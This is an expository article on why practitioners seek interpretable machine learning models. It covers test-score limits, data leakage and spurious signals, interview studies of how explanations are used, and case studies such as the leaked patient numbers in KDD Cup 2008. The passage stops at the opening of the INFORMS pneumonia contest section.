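# Why practitioners want interpretable machine learning models: finding data leakage, choosing models and supporting decisions

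## Why a good test score may not be enough

Machine learning produces a program from examples instead of from rules that a person writes out. In supervised learning, the most common form, each example pairs some inputs (the features) with a known answer (the label). A bank that wants to predict which borrowers will repay can train a model on its old loan files, with income, debts and years in work as features and whether the borrower repaid as the label. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs closely fit the labels. The model can then use a new applicant's features to predict whether they will repay.

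Many accurate models are too complex for anyone to follow. A neural network can have millions of adjustable numbers, and its developer cannot tell from reading them why it rated a particular applicant a bad risk. Practitioners often ask for an explanation of what a prediction is based on, and what they want is usually called interpretability. It is not obvious why they should want it, because developers can already test a model on cases with known answers, a well-tried check that doesn't require understanding how the model works.

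### What a test score measures

A model can do well on its training examples simply by memorising them, so developers keep some labelled examples out of training and use them to estimate how well the model will do on new cases. These are the held-out data. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes machine learning as turning on this "one simple trick". The score itself is an average. For a model $f$ and $n$ held-out examples with features $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, it is

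$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the metric, the rule that sets a penalty for each prediction. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one costs 0, $\hat{R}$ is just the share of mistakes. The bank cares about a different quantity, the expected error $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, which is the average penalty over the whole population of possible cases. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out when the score is a fair estimate of the expected error. The held-out examples must have played no part in building the model. They must be independent draws from a single population, and there must be enough of them for chance to average out.

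A test score is a good guide to how a model will perform in deployment, its use on real cases after developers have built and tested it, only if those cases resemble the held-out ones. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, advise developers to decide what will be new in deployment before they split the data. For example, a developer might have 600 short stretches of brain recording from 30 people. If the developer shuffles the stretches and holds some out at random, the same people appear in both training and test data, and the score measures how well the model handles new recordings from people it was trained on. A clinic needs to know how well the model will work on new people, and for that purpose the sample size is 30. Repeating the shuffle many times makes the score steadier but no closer to the figure the clinic needs.

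Even a carefully built test can overestimate how well a model will do on new data. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a famous collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure. Established models did about 11–14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. Recht's team attributed the drop more to subtle differences in how the two sets were assembled than to any tuning of models to the old set. So a held-out score can be a poor guide to how often a model will err but still a good guide to which of two models is better, at least when the new data come from nearly the same source.

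The metric can also be wrong for the purpose. Counting mistakes gives them all equal weight, but few users consider them equally serious. *Medical Data Mining*, an IBM research report by Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009), describes a competition task in which entrants had to list patients who were certainly free of breast cancer. Sending a sick patient home is so harmful that a single cancer patient on the list disqualified the entry, so a model with excellent average accuracy could still fail. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a subtler case from weather forecasting. The neural network GraphCast beat an established operational system on several standard measures, yet its longer-range forecasts are often blurry, because blurring hedges against uncertainty, and the usual measures tend to penalise errors on storms too lightly. An office that issues storm warnings would need to know that before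 switching to GraphCast.

### Leakage, spurious signals and dataset shift

Some faults in the data can give a model an excellent score on held-out data. Data leakage occurs when the data used to build or test a model contains information about the answer that will not legitimately be available in deployment. Rosset and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts sickness from the number of work days a person has missed. Its predictions will look impressive but be useless, since people miss work because they are already ill. A legitimate feature is one whose value the user would have when making the prediction, before the outcome. Holding out data does not prevent this problem, because the held-out records also include the sick days.

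A spurious signal is an input feature that correlates with the answer in the collected data but not reliably elsewhere. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a hypothetical lender whose data show that applicants in Oxford shoes repay and applicants in sneakers default. The lender can see the shoes before deciding on a loan, so this is not data leakage. But wearing Oxfords does not make anyone more able to repay. Once the lender starts approving loans based on footwear, applicants will learn to wear Oxfords, and the shoes will no longer predict repayment.

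Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to build and test a model and the data the model receives in deployment. The same chapter gives the example of a shop's recommendation system that works all winter but keeps offering Santa hats long after Christmas.

In practice these faults occur together. The chapter gives a first-hand example of a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had samples from patients but found healthy men harder to recruit, so it took blood from university students. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or drinking habits, none of which would separate sick from healthy among the men who would take the test. It would have done almost as well on held-out samples from the same collection. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever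 Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) explains that held-out examples often share the accidental pattern of the training examples, so the score stays high throughout development and can drop sharply in use.

The direct remedy is to test the model on held-out data from, for example, a later month or another hospital. Such data are often unavailable when the decision to deploy must be made, and a developer who doesn't suspect a problem has little reason to collect them. This is one reason to examine what a model relies on.

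### Readable models and explanations after the fact

One option is to use an interpretable model, whose form is simple enough for a person to read directly how inputs produce the output. For example, a loan scorecard might add points for income and subtract them for missed payments. Interpretability depends more on the model's form than on the particular numbers in it. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) notes that Newton's law of gravitation would be just as readable with a different constant.

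The alternative is a post hoc explanation, an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. A common kind is feature attribution, which scores each input feature's contribution to a prediction. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) does this by fitting a small linear model to a complex model's outputs for inputs similar to the case being explained.

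In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) points out that a linear model with very many inputs, or a very deep decision tree, may be harder for a person to follow than a compact neural network. A linear model's weights can also mislead. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the features include old age, infancy or immune deficiency. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) still treats the formal conditions for calling a model interpretable as an open question.

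Post hoc explanations may be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models from the start, and that trying to explain opaque ones is likely to perpetuate bad practice. Lipton is more open to post hoc methods because they let developers keep an accurate model unchanged, but warns that a method designed to placate its audience can produce plausible but misleading explanations.

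### Trusting a prediction and trusting a model

Explanations are supposed to help people decide what to trust. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, distinguishes trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed.

When a model predicts that a patient has flu, the doctor has to decide whether to trust that prediction. If an explanation shows that sneezing and headache counted towards flu and the absence of fatigue counted against it, the doctor can compare this with medical knowledge and with the patient's condition. A hospital considering the system has to judge the model as a whole, and a single explanation gives little evidence for that. Ribeiro and colleagues propose showing a small set of explained predictions, using an algorithm to pick ones that together cover the most important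 features without much repetition.

Judging a model is different from judging one of its predictions, because a sound model will be wrong about some patients and a model that depends on a leak will be right about most of its test cases. Lipton adds that it matters which cases a model gets wrong, as well as how many. If it makes mistakes where people would also make them, little is lost by letting it decide. But if it fails on cases that people find easy, there may always be an advantage in keeping a person in charge.

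### Where the demand comes from

Lipton points out that computing a test score takes only a model's predictions and the true labels, so if people still want an interpretation, the score must leave out something they care about. He concludes that the demand arises from a mismatch between the formal objective, which is performance on a test set, and the real consequences of deployment. An employer that hires by algorithm wants productive staff but also wants to act ethically and lawfully, and ethics and legality are hard to turn into a number that a training procedure can optimise. A medical researcher may want to find causes, while training uses any correlation that reduces error. People may also change their behaviour in response to a model. For example, they can improve a credit rating by requesting higher credit limits and spending as before, which doesn't make them more able to repay.

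In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that people need interpretability when the problem has not been fully specified. If some requirements for a good solution have not been written down, no one can fully optimise a model to meet them or test whether it does. They distinguish this incompleteness from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and reason with it, whereas incompleteness leaves a bias of unknown size. For example, no one can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control may ignore whether patients will keep to the treatment.

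Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that many systems need no explanation, including ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Either a bad result has no serious consequences, or people have studied the problem and validated the system in real use so thoroughly that they trust it despite its imperfections. Mistakes in collision avoidance can be serious, so high stakes alone do not make an explanation necessary.

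Both arguments explain why people ask for explanations, but they don't show that explanations give people what they need. Lipton allows that richer metrics could close part of the gap, and the rule in the breast cancer competition did something similar. Doshi-Velez and Kim call explanations only one way to make the gaps visible. An explanation improves on a score only if it is faithful enough and the reader knows something that the data lack, such as that sick days follow illness, or that a person's shoes don't cause them to repay a loan. A reader without that knowledge could see the same explanation and approve the model.

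### One word for several aims

Lipton also warns that "interpretability" has no single meaning. People who ask for it may want grounds for trust, clues about causes, assurance that a model will work in unfamiliar conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, or a check on fairness. A method can serve one of these aims without serving another. For example, a diagnostic model that points to similar past cases may help a doctor think without showing how the model works. Lipton therefore asks anyone who claims interpretability to define it, and anyone who offers post hoc explanations to state an objective and show evidence of meeting it.

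Some interpretability research is still criticized for not informing practical decisions. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging this research by the concrete decisions it makes possible outside the research itself. They report that 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on this theme were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable.

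Interpretable models have three practical uses. The first is finding faults. A developer who learns that a model relies on a leaked or spurious feature can remove the feature or collect new data. The second is choosing which of several candidate models to deploy, since their scores may not show which will work well in practice. The third is decision support, where a person uses a model's prediction as advice in making the final decision and needs to know when to follow it and when to overrule it.

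## What practitioners say they need explanations for

Interviews with people who build or work with machine learning models give some evidence of which explanations organisations want and who reads them. The studies are small, with 15 to about 50 participants each, and the researchers recruited mostly through their own contacts, professional networks and public profiles. Their counts therefore can't be used to estimate how common a need or practice is across the profession.

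### Teams with and without explanation tools

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) describes interviews with roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not use explanation tools. Fiddler Labs, which sells such tools, led the interviews with this group. The interviewers asked what the team used models for, how it developed them, what its "pain points" were in deploying them, and whether explainability would help.

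Most of these data scientists struggled to work out why a model did badly on certain inputs, and they wanted guidance on which features to add or drop. One had 60 features and wondered whether five would do as well. Several worried about dataset shift after deployment. They could measure how far each feature had drifted, but they also wanted to know whether the model relied on the drifting features. Companies whose models affected customers directly wanted reasons to give those customers, for instance when someone complained about a decision. In finance, internal risk and legal teams had to review every model before use, and the data scientists hoped explanations would help show that a model was sound.

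A question that presents explanations as the solution encourages people to agree, and a vendor has a reason to ask it that way. So the answers are better evidence of the problems these teams had than of demand for explanations. Some of these problems can also be solved more directly. For example, a developer can find out whether five features work as well as 60 by training a second model on the five and comparing the two models' scores on held-out data.

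The other set of interviews, with about thirty people at some twenty organisations, covered explanations already in use. Most of the organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups. About a third of the interviewees were executives and half were research scientists or engineers. The interviewers asked what kinds of explanation each organisation used, for whom, and at what point in the work.

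Feature attribution was by far the most common kind of explanation, usually in the form of Shapley values. These come from a rule in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the features are the players, the prediction is the winnings, and each feature's score is its share. Exact shares take too long to compute when there are many features, so organisations use approximations.

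Bhatt and colleagues tabulate eight selected uses of explanations. In five, the readers were machine learning engineers, including quality assurance engineers. In the other three, they were loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. No explanation went to the borrower, the insured driver or the person whose post a moderator removed. The paper concludes that engineers and data scientists, rather than end users, are overwhelmingly the main readers, and that they use explanations to check models before deployment. It defines "end user" loosely enough to include a loan officer who acts on a prediction, so the evidence that explanations seldom reach end users is strongest for the people the decisions affect.

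One company in the study was building software to recognise drivers' facial expressions on video, and its engineers checked it using heatmaps that marked which parts of a picture counted most towards a prediction. A detector for raised cheeks turned out to rely on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. The engineers could find such patterns by looking at a few videos, but they could not do this for 100 million frames, because averaging heatmaps across different pictures produces nothing meaningful.

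Organisations kept explanations internal for several reasons. Explanations often differed from the judgement of domain experts, which organisations treated as the standard, so someone had to check each one before it was shared. Some methods were too slow to run while a customer waited, and some could reveal private data about people in the training set. One insurer wanted to tell drivers which past customers had most influenced their premium, but the calculation took too long. When the insurer let it finish, many of the influential customers were the same few unusual drivers, regardless of whose premium was being explained.

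### Five uses in public policy

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020) give a wider list of purposes in *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*. They drew it from their own experience of more than a hundred projects with government agencies and non-profits, not from interviews. The list shows where explanations could be useful, but not how often people use them. Their running example is a system that predicts which police officers are at risk of an incident such as unjustified use of force, so that the department can offer them counselling or training, or change their duties.

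| Purpose | Who reads the explanation | Example from the police system |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging the model | Developers | The model relies on the state of an investigation, which the department settles long after the incident |
| Trust and adoption | Policymakers, regulators and staff who act on predictions | A senior officer learns that many past investigations raise the risk score |
| Whether to intervene | Staff who act on predictions | Internal affairs judges whether the grounds for flagging an officer are credible |
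| Which intervention to choose | Staff who act on predictions | A run of high-stress call-outs suggests a change of duties |
| Recourse | The person affected | A flagged officer disputes wrong data or learns what would lower the score |

Amarasinghe and colleagues name both data leakage and spurious correlations under debugging. They write that developers often find these problems by looking at explanations and noticing that a feature that should be useless is highly predictive, but they give no figure for how often this happens.

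Deciding whether to intervene is a different task, because even a good model of a rare event will be wrong about most of the cases it picks out. Suppose 5% of homes contain a lead hazard and 30% of the homes that a model picks out do. Inspectors who follow the model will find six times as many hazards per visit as inspectors who choose at random, but they will still find no hazard on 70% of their visits. If an explanation let them recognise some of the bad picks, the inspectors and the model together would do better than the model alone. The paper presents this as a possibility to be tested. Explanations might also help practitioners choose an intervention. A student may be at risk of not graduating because of one difficult course, bullying or a long journey to school, and each calls for different help. However, the paper cautions that the features a model weighs heavily need not be causes.

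### Doctors and policy researchers

The people in the middle rows of the table are experts in medicine or social policy but usually know little about machine learning. For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 of them for half an hour each. Fourteen were doctors who also did research and used explanations to understand models that diagnose diseases, from diabetes to rare cancers. Twelve were policy researchers who studied models of financial decisions such as loan approvals. All 26 already used LIME or SHAP, which is based on Shapley values.

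The interviewers asked 26 practitioners how they used explanations, what they liked and disliked about them, and what would make them comfortable to use in daily work. All 26 looked at the five to eight features with the most influence on a prediction, and 21 also checked whether particular features counted for or against the prediction. All 26 liked getting some understanding of a complex model, but 24 disliked having no way to tell how accurate an explanation was. One asked, "How do you expect me to use it meaningfully?" Only 11 understood in technical detail how LIME works, and none understood any other explanation method at that level.

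Nearly all of them wanted to ask follow-up questions, as they would with a colleague who had reached a surprising diagnosis, and 25 were dissatisfied that explanations did not allow a conversation. Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a dialogue system for this purpose, and they asked about dialogue directly when a participant did not raise it. Most participants raised it first, so the wish was probably not just a response to the question.

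The sample included only regular users, so it cannot show how many doctors or officials want explanations. The participants also used explanations mainly to study models. A doctor studying a diagnostic model for research has time to compare features across many cases, and in some ways works more like an engineer auditing a model than a doctor treating a patient.

### How rare explanations are in finished products

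Only one of the 42 practitioners interviewed for *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023) reported using explainability techniques in production to make a system more trustworthy. The interviews were about what goes wrong in software that contains machine learning, and the researchers did not seek out users of explanations. Fourteen of the practitioners worked for the study's industrial partner, the Montreal company MoovAI, and the researchers found nearly all the others through their profiles on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

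The researchers later excluded six interviews, mostly because the person lacked relevant experience or because of a language barrier, so one in 36 is arguably the fairer figure. The interviewers asked about problems at each stage of a project, from collecting data to maintaining the finished model. The count is also narrow, since it would leave out an engineer who looked at feature attributions while debugging and never showed them to anyone. The result is therefore compatible with what Bhatt's team found among organisations that had adopted explanations.

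Côté and colleagues also heard why some practitioners hesitate to use explanations. Some interviewees found the output too technical to pass on to managers or customers. Others distrusted it, including one who had seen a Shapley value indicate that a variable favoured an outcome when she expected the opposite. She said that this produced "more questions than answers". A surprising score may mean that the model has learned something wrong, which a developer hopes to discover, or that the explanation is unfaithful, and the score alone does not show which. Another interviewee avoided the problem in an application with regulatory constraints by choosing an interpretable model.

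### Interviews from 2025 and 2026

In more recent studies, practitioners put more weight on persuading other people. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people in industry and universities who worked on explaining models that process text. Most said their main motivation was to justify a model's outputs to users and win their trust, and debugging came second. An interviewee at a consultancy wanted explanations to "remove the blockage" in adopting AI and to reassure clients such as doctors, who were afraid of a system that gave no reasons. Seven interviewees, including some in finance and medicine, had projects in which explanations were a firm requirement. Eleven said the methods they used were not good enough for their purposes.

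Reassuring a client is a weaker aim than helping the client judge the system. If a hospital accepts a system because it comes with explanations, the supplier has succeeded in reassuring it, whether or not the hospital was right to accept.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 people who had used post hoc explanations, 24 of them at universities. Participants described a recent project and could choose several answers to each question. Twenty had wanted to understand patterns in their data, 20 to increase trust and 18 to debug or improve a model. The intended readers were machine learning researchers and practitioners in 21 cases, experts in other fields in 17, and non-experts in 10. This readership is broader than the one in Bhatt's table, but the two are hard to compare because the table records selected uses inside organisations, while the survey asked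 a mostly academic group about their intended readers.

*Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues, September 2026) is a closer comparison. It reports interviews with 15 engineers, data scientists and product managers at nine news organisations, including the BBC, the *Los Angeles Times* and *Der Spiegel*. Their teams build the software that recommends articles to readers, and seven of the nine organisations tailor recommendations to the individual. The interviewers asked participants how they debugged and tried to understand their models, and whether they had considered explanation tools.

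None of the organisations explicitly used an explainability algorithm. When recommendations looked odd, engineers picked a few users and checked by hand what those users and similar ones had read. One product manager thought the team's engineers "probably use everything", including feature attribution, but did not know. Earlier studies found that explanations were most often used by engineers to check their own models, but in these organisations that use was informal or absent.

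News readers were given few or no explanations. One engineer recalled that only one person, a student, had written in to ask about a recommender in its first year. Others feared that explanations would clutter the page or prompt complaints. A few organisations hoped to try them later but had more urgent work, such as replacing old infrastructure. The need for explanations may simply be weak in news recommendation. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that a system needs no explanation when its errors have no serious consequences, and this would apply to many poor article suggestions, though not all. At one organisation the software linked a report of arson at a synagogue to an article about Holocaust Memorial Day. Editors objected that the pairing might be inappropriate, but they could see this from the two articles without an explanation of the software.

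Three of the organisations had built dashboards that show their editors how recommendations behave, such as how diverse they are. At one of them, staff also explain which features matter to the model. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) had found something similar when they interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*. They distinguished the people who build a model, those who try to break it and those who use its results. Their interviewees valued interpretability as much for building trust among these colleagues as for building trust in the model. An editor who can see that the software follows the newspaper's rules is more likely to let the engineers automate part of the front page.

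The newer interviews suggest that practitioners now talk more about clients and other outsiders, though the explanations they produce still go mostly to colleagues. This reading is tentative because no team has asked comparable organisations the same questions at two different dates, and the answers vary at least as much by industry as by year.

### What the law asks for

Legal demand for explanations is strongest where a model makes decisions about people. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused a loan to a statement of the specific reasons. In the European Union, Articles 13 to 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation give people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the regulation also lets them contest the decision and request human intervention. The EU's newer AI Act adds transparency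 duties for high-risk systems, but the industry experts Dhaini and colleagues interviewed found it hard to tell what these require. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed 20 finance professionals, most of them in Europe, between April and November 2025. Many treated compliance as a precondition for discussing a system's other merits, and one said explainability was "for the regulator mostly". By contrast, only three of the 34 people in the largely academic survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues named compliance as a goal.

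A refused applicant needs something different from what an engineer needs. The applicant wants to know about one decision, in terms that they can check or act on. A counterfactual explanation is one way to provide this, by finding the smallest change to the application that would have reversed the outcome. If $x$ stands for the applicant's features, $f$ for the model and $d$ for a measure of distance between two applications, the method looks for the altered application $c$ that solves

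$$\min_{c}\; d(x, c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(c) \neq f(x)$$

The bank can then tell the applicant, for example, that it would have approved the loan if their income had been $5,000 higher. The nearest $c$ is not always helpful, since it may require the applicant to be ten years younger. Developers therefore have to restrict which features can change.

An engineer learns little from that answer because it describes how the model treats one applicant and others like them, whereas leakage and spurious signals are faults in what the model has learned from the data as a whole. A lender could send every refused applicant an accurate reason and still be running a model that will fail next year. Explanations that data scientists can use may also be unclear to other people. A data scientist in the study by Evite and colleagues had built a credit model that used signals such as how often customers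 logged in to the bank's app, and showed its SHAP plots to the business team. The team was used to the coefficients of older regression models and could not understand the plots, so the data scientist had to translate them into words by hand.

### Whether the explanations helped

All of these studies rely on what people say about their work, and none compared the same work done with and without explanations. Participants were mostly positive about explanations. Of the 34 users whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 15 said that explanations had helped significantly with their goals, 11 said moderately, and one said not at all.

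The same people were much less sure that the explanations were right. Fifteen said they had not known how to check an explanation's quality. Eight had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and five of those expected them to be correct because the explanations fitted what they already believed. That is a poor test for finding faults, because the most useful explanations are those that contradict the developer's expectations. Eighteen of the 34 had chosen a method because it was easy to use or well documented, while 10 cited rigorous research behind it.

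Moshkovitz and colleagues add that satisfied users may have been more willing to answer the survey. They also cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists were enthusiastic about explanation tools that they misunderstood and misused.

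## How leakage enters data and how it is found

Developers hope that explanations will expose data leakage, among other faults. But people were finding leaks by examining the data, the scores and the code long before they had tools for explaining models. For this purpose, explanations are worth the effort only if they help developers find leaks that those checks miss, or find leaks sooner than those checks would.

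### Which information is legitimate

The definition of leakage in terms of legitimacy, which later researchers still cite, comes from *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012), an extended version of a 2011 conference paper. What counts as legitimate depends on the task. Rosset and colleagues point out that a feature doesn't have to cause the outcome to be legitimate. A falling barometer does not cause a storm, but a forecaster may use it because the reading is available beforehand.

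When the task is to predict the future, whether a feature is legitimate depends mostly on timing. Suppose a user predicts the answer $y_i$ for case $i$ at time $t_i$, and the answer appears at a later time $t_i + \Delta t$. The features $x_i$ in the training data must then hold the values that were known at $t_i$. According to Rosset and colleagues, data that meet this requirement are free of leakage, but the requirement is hard to meet when an organisation keeps updating its records.

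Some of the same researchers ran into this difficulty at IBM, where they predicted which companies would buy the firm's products. Their features described each company's dealings with IBM up to a fixed date, such as the end of 2006, and the target was whether the company bought a given product in the following year. Adding text from the companies' websites improved the model. But the researchers could get only the current versions of the sites, and companies that had bought IBM's WebSphere software often mentioned it there. The word "WebSphere" seemed to predict a purchase when it was probably a result of one. The team deleted the obvious product names by hand and accepted that subtler traces might remain.

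Claudia Perlich, who worked on that project, gives another example in an interview for Data Skeptic's *Predictive Models on Random Data*. Researchers at Amazon wanted to use customers' purchases in other categories to predict who would buy jewellery. In their model, customers who had bought nothing else were extremely likely to buy jewellery. Amazon had records only of people who had bought something, so these customers must have bought jewellery. With dated purchases, the researchers could have predicted who would buy jewellery next month from everything bought so far, and the pattern would have disappeared.

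Kaufman and colleagues recommend preventing leaks in two steps. First, whoever manages the organisation's data marks which values are legitimate for which predictions. Then, in what they call a learn-predict separation, the modeller makes sure the model learns only from data that would be legitimate to use when predicting the test cases. For example, if a bank tests a model on people who applied in 2023, it should not train the model on loans whose outcomes became known only in 2024, even if every feature in those files is legitimate.

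### Eight types of leakage

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) examines scientific papers that use a model's performance as evidence for a claim, and sorts their leakage errors into eight types.

| Source of the leak | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data are not cleanly separated | No test set | Researchers score a model on the examples it learned from |
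| | Joint preprocessing | A developer copies rare cases to balance the data and splits it afterwards, so copies end up on both sides |
| | Joint feature selection | A developer keeps the features that predict best across all the data, including the test cases |
| | Duplicates | The same record appears in training and test data |
| The model uses illegitimate features | No subtypes | A model predicts high blood pressure from the use of drugs that treat it |
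| The test data do not represent the cases the claim is about | Temporal leakage | Some test cases are older than the training cases |
| | Dependence between samples | Tissue samples from one patient appear in both training and test data |
| | Sampling bias | A study of autism diagnosis leaves out borderline cases |

Kapoor and Narayanan do not divide illegitimate features any further because recognising them takes knowledge of the subject. In the example of the blood pressure drugs, a doctor examining a new patient would not yet know whether the patient took them, and if the doctor did know, the prediction would be trivial.

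The taxonomy covers errors that the timing requirement would not rule out, such as testing a model meant for new patients on the patients it was trained on. It also stretches the term "leakage" to include sampling bias, which Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge earlier researchers had not counted. They include it because it has the same effect on the score and, in their view, the same cause, a spurious link between features and outcome. The shared cause is debatable in the autism example, where leaving out the borderline cases mainly makes the test cases easier than those seen in practice.

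What an explanation could reveal depends on the type of leakage. Someone can notice an illegitimate feature in a list of feature scores. But a model tested on duplicates of its training examples may rely on sensible features, so the list may not reveal the fault, which is in how the developer split the data.

### How many papers leakage affects

Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews in which researchers had examined machine learning papers in their own fields. Every review reported leakage, and together they identified 294 affected papers across 17 fields. An earlier version, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), gave 329 papers from 20 reviews, and people still quote both figures. A stricter count of one radiology review may explain much of the drop, since the earlier version counted all 62 papers in that review as affected and their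 current list counts 16. That list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers from 41 reviews in 30 fields by May 2024.

These totals are lower bounds, because fields use different names for the same errors, which makes the reviews hard to find, and most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. The essay *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* calls the total of about 650 probably a vast underestimate, because researchers who check a field systematically often find leakage in most of the studies they sample. The share of papers with problems varies widely between reviews, though. On the Princeton list, a review of legal research found problems in 156 of 171 papers, while a review of neuroimaging found them in 18 of 122. The list includes only reviews that found errors, so it can't provide a rate for science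 as a whole.

Some of the errors are elementary. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for research that uses machine learning, cites a review of 100 neuropsychiatry studies that claimed to predict patients' outcomes. Forty-five reported only how well the model fitted its training data.

Other leaks are almost invisible to a reader. Kapoor and Narayanan reran the analyses behind papers on predicting civil wars. Political scientists working on this problem believed that complex models greatly outperformed logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. Four papers had compared the two and reported that the complex models did better. In one, the researchers had estimated missing values for the training and test data together, so information from the test cases could influence the training data. Two more incorrectly reused a data set whose missing values had been filled in, and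 the fourth used features that stood in for the outcome. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected these errors, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression in any of the four.

No one could have found these errors from the published text, so Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers complete a "model info sheet" of 21 questions, in which they argue that their model is free of each type of leakage. A researcher can still answer wrongly, and outsiders can verify the answers only if they can rerun the analysis.

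### The patient numbers in KDD Cup 2008

Siemens Medical Solutions organised KDD Cup 2008, the breast cancer contest with the strict rule about healthy patients. It supplied X-ray images of 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer. Its software had marked 102,294 suspicious spots, 623 of them malignant, and described each with 117 numerical features. Siemens did not reveal what the features meant.

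*Breast Cancer Identification* (Perlich, Melville and colleagues, 2008) describes the winning team's entry. Each patient had an identification number that should have been unrelated to cancer. When the team plotted the data by patient number, the patients fell into three widely separated ranges. The cancer rate was 36% in the lowest range, 1% in the middle one and 1.7% in the highest. In the highest range, all 18 cancer patients but only three healthy patients had numbers below 4,870,000, so the team split that range in two.

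| Patient number | Patients | Patients with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 18 patients (86%) |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | None |

The same pattern held in the contest's test data, so a held-out score would not have exposed it.

The contest's first task was to rank the spots by how likely they were to be malignant. The organisers wanted a model that found as many cancer patients as possible with few false alarms. They plotted the share of cancer patients found against the number of false alarms per image, and scored each entry by the area under this curve between 0.2 and 0.3 false alarms. The best possible score was 0.1. On the team's held-out data, adding the patient groups raised a linear model's score from 0.0834 to 0.0882, which means that the average share of cancer patients found in that range rose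 from about 83% to 88%. The team's final entry, which included other improvements, won with 0.0933 against 0.089 for the runner-up, a margin about as large as the linear model's gain from the leak.

The patient numbers helped far more in the second task, where the longest list of healthy patients won. When Perlich's team ranked patients without the numbers, the first cancer patient typically appeared within about 200 places. With the numbers, the first one appeared at around place 1,100. The team submitted a list of 1,020 patients and beat the next best entry by a wide margin.

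The team suspected that Siemens had combined data from several institutions, such as a screening centre where few patients had cancer and a treatment centre where many did. The organisers later explained that they had drawn cases from different time periods to include more cancers. In either case, the number reflected how Siemens had assembled the data.

Perlich and colleagues doubted that deleting the patient number would be enough, because the images might also differ between sources, for example in machine settings. They tested this by training a model to predict a patient's group from the 117 image features alone. They used only benign spots, since malignant ones would have given away the groups with the most cancer. The model recognised patients from the lowest range of patient numbers with an AUC of 0.865 and those from the highest with an AUC of 0.75. The lowest range had a cancer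 rate of 36% and the highest had no cancer at all, so membership of these groups was a good clue to the diagnosis even without any sign of a tumour.

The team concluded that every entrant had probably benefited from the leak without knowing it, and that all the reported scores were likely to be higher than the models would achieve on a new population. The experiment supports the first conclusion by showing that the image features reveal a patient's group, but it doesn't measure how much any entrant's score rose as a result. The features can't have revealed the groups completely, because adding the patient number still improved the model. Some of the differences may also have come from the patients' ages or other characteristics rather than from the equipment.

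Rosset and colleagues question whether using the patient number is necessarily leakage. If the groups came from regions with different rates of breast cancer, and doctors would use the model in those same regions, a patient's region would be a legitimate feature, though it would be better to record it directly. If patients were put in a group because they already had cancer, as seems to have happened here, the number reveals the diagnosis the model is supposed to predict. The data alone can't show which explanation is correct, so someone has to find out how the organisers collected them.

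Deleting the patient number before the contest would have left the leak in the images and made it much harder to find. Perlich says in the interview that she could prove something was badly wrong with the data only because she had been bold enough to put the number into a model.

### Deleted diagnoses in the INFORMS contest

The same team won a second medical contest that year, run by INFORMS, a professional society for operations research. Entrants had to identify the hospital records of patients who caught pneumonia during their stay. Each record listed up to four diagnosis codes. These could include the code for pneumonia, so the organisers deleted it wherever it appeared and left everything else in place.

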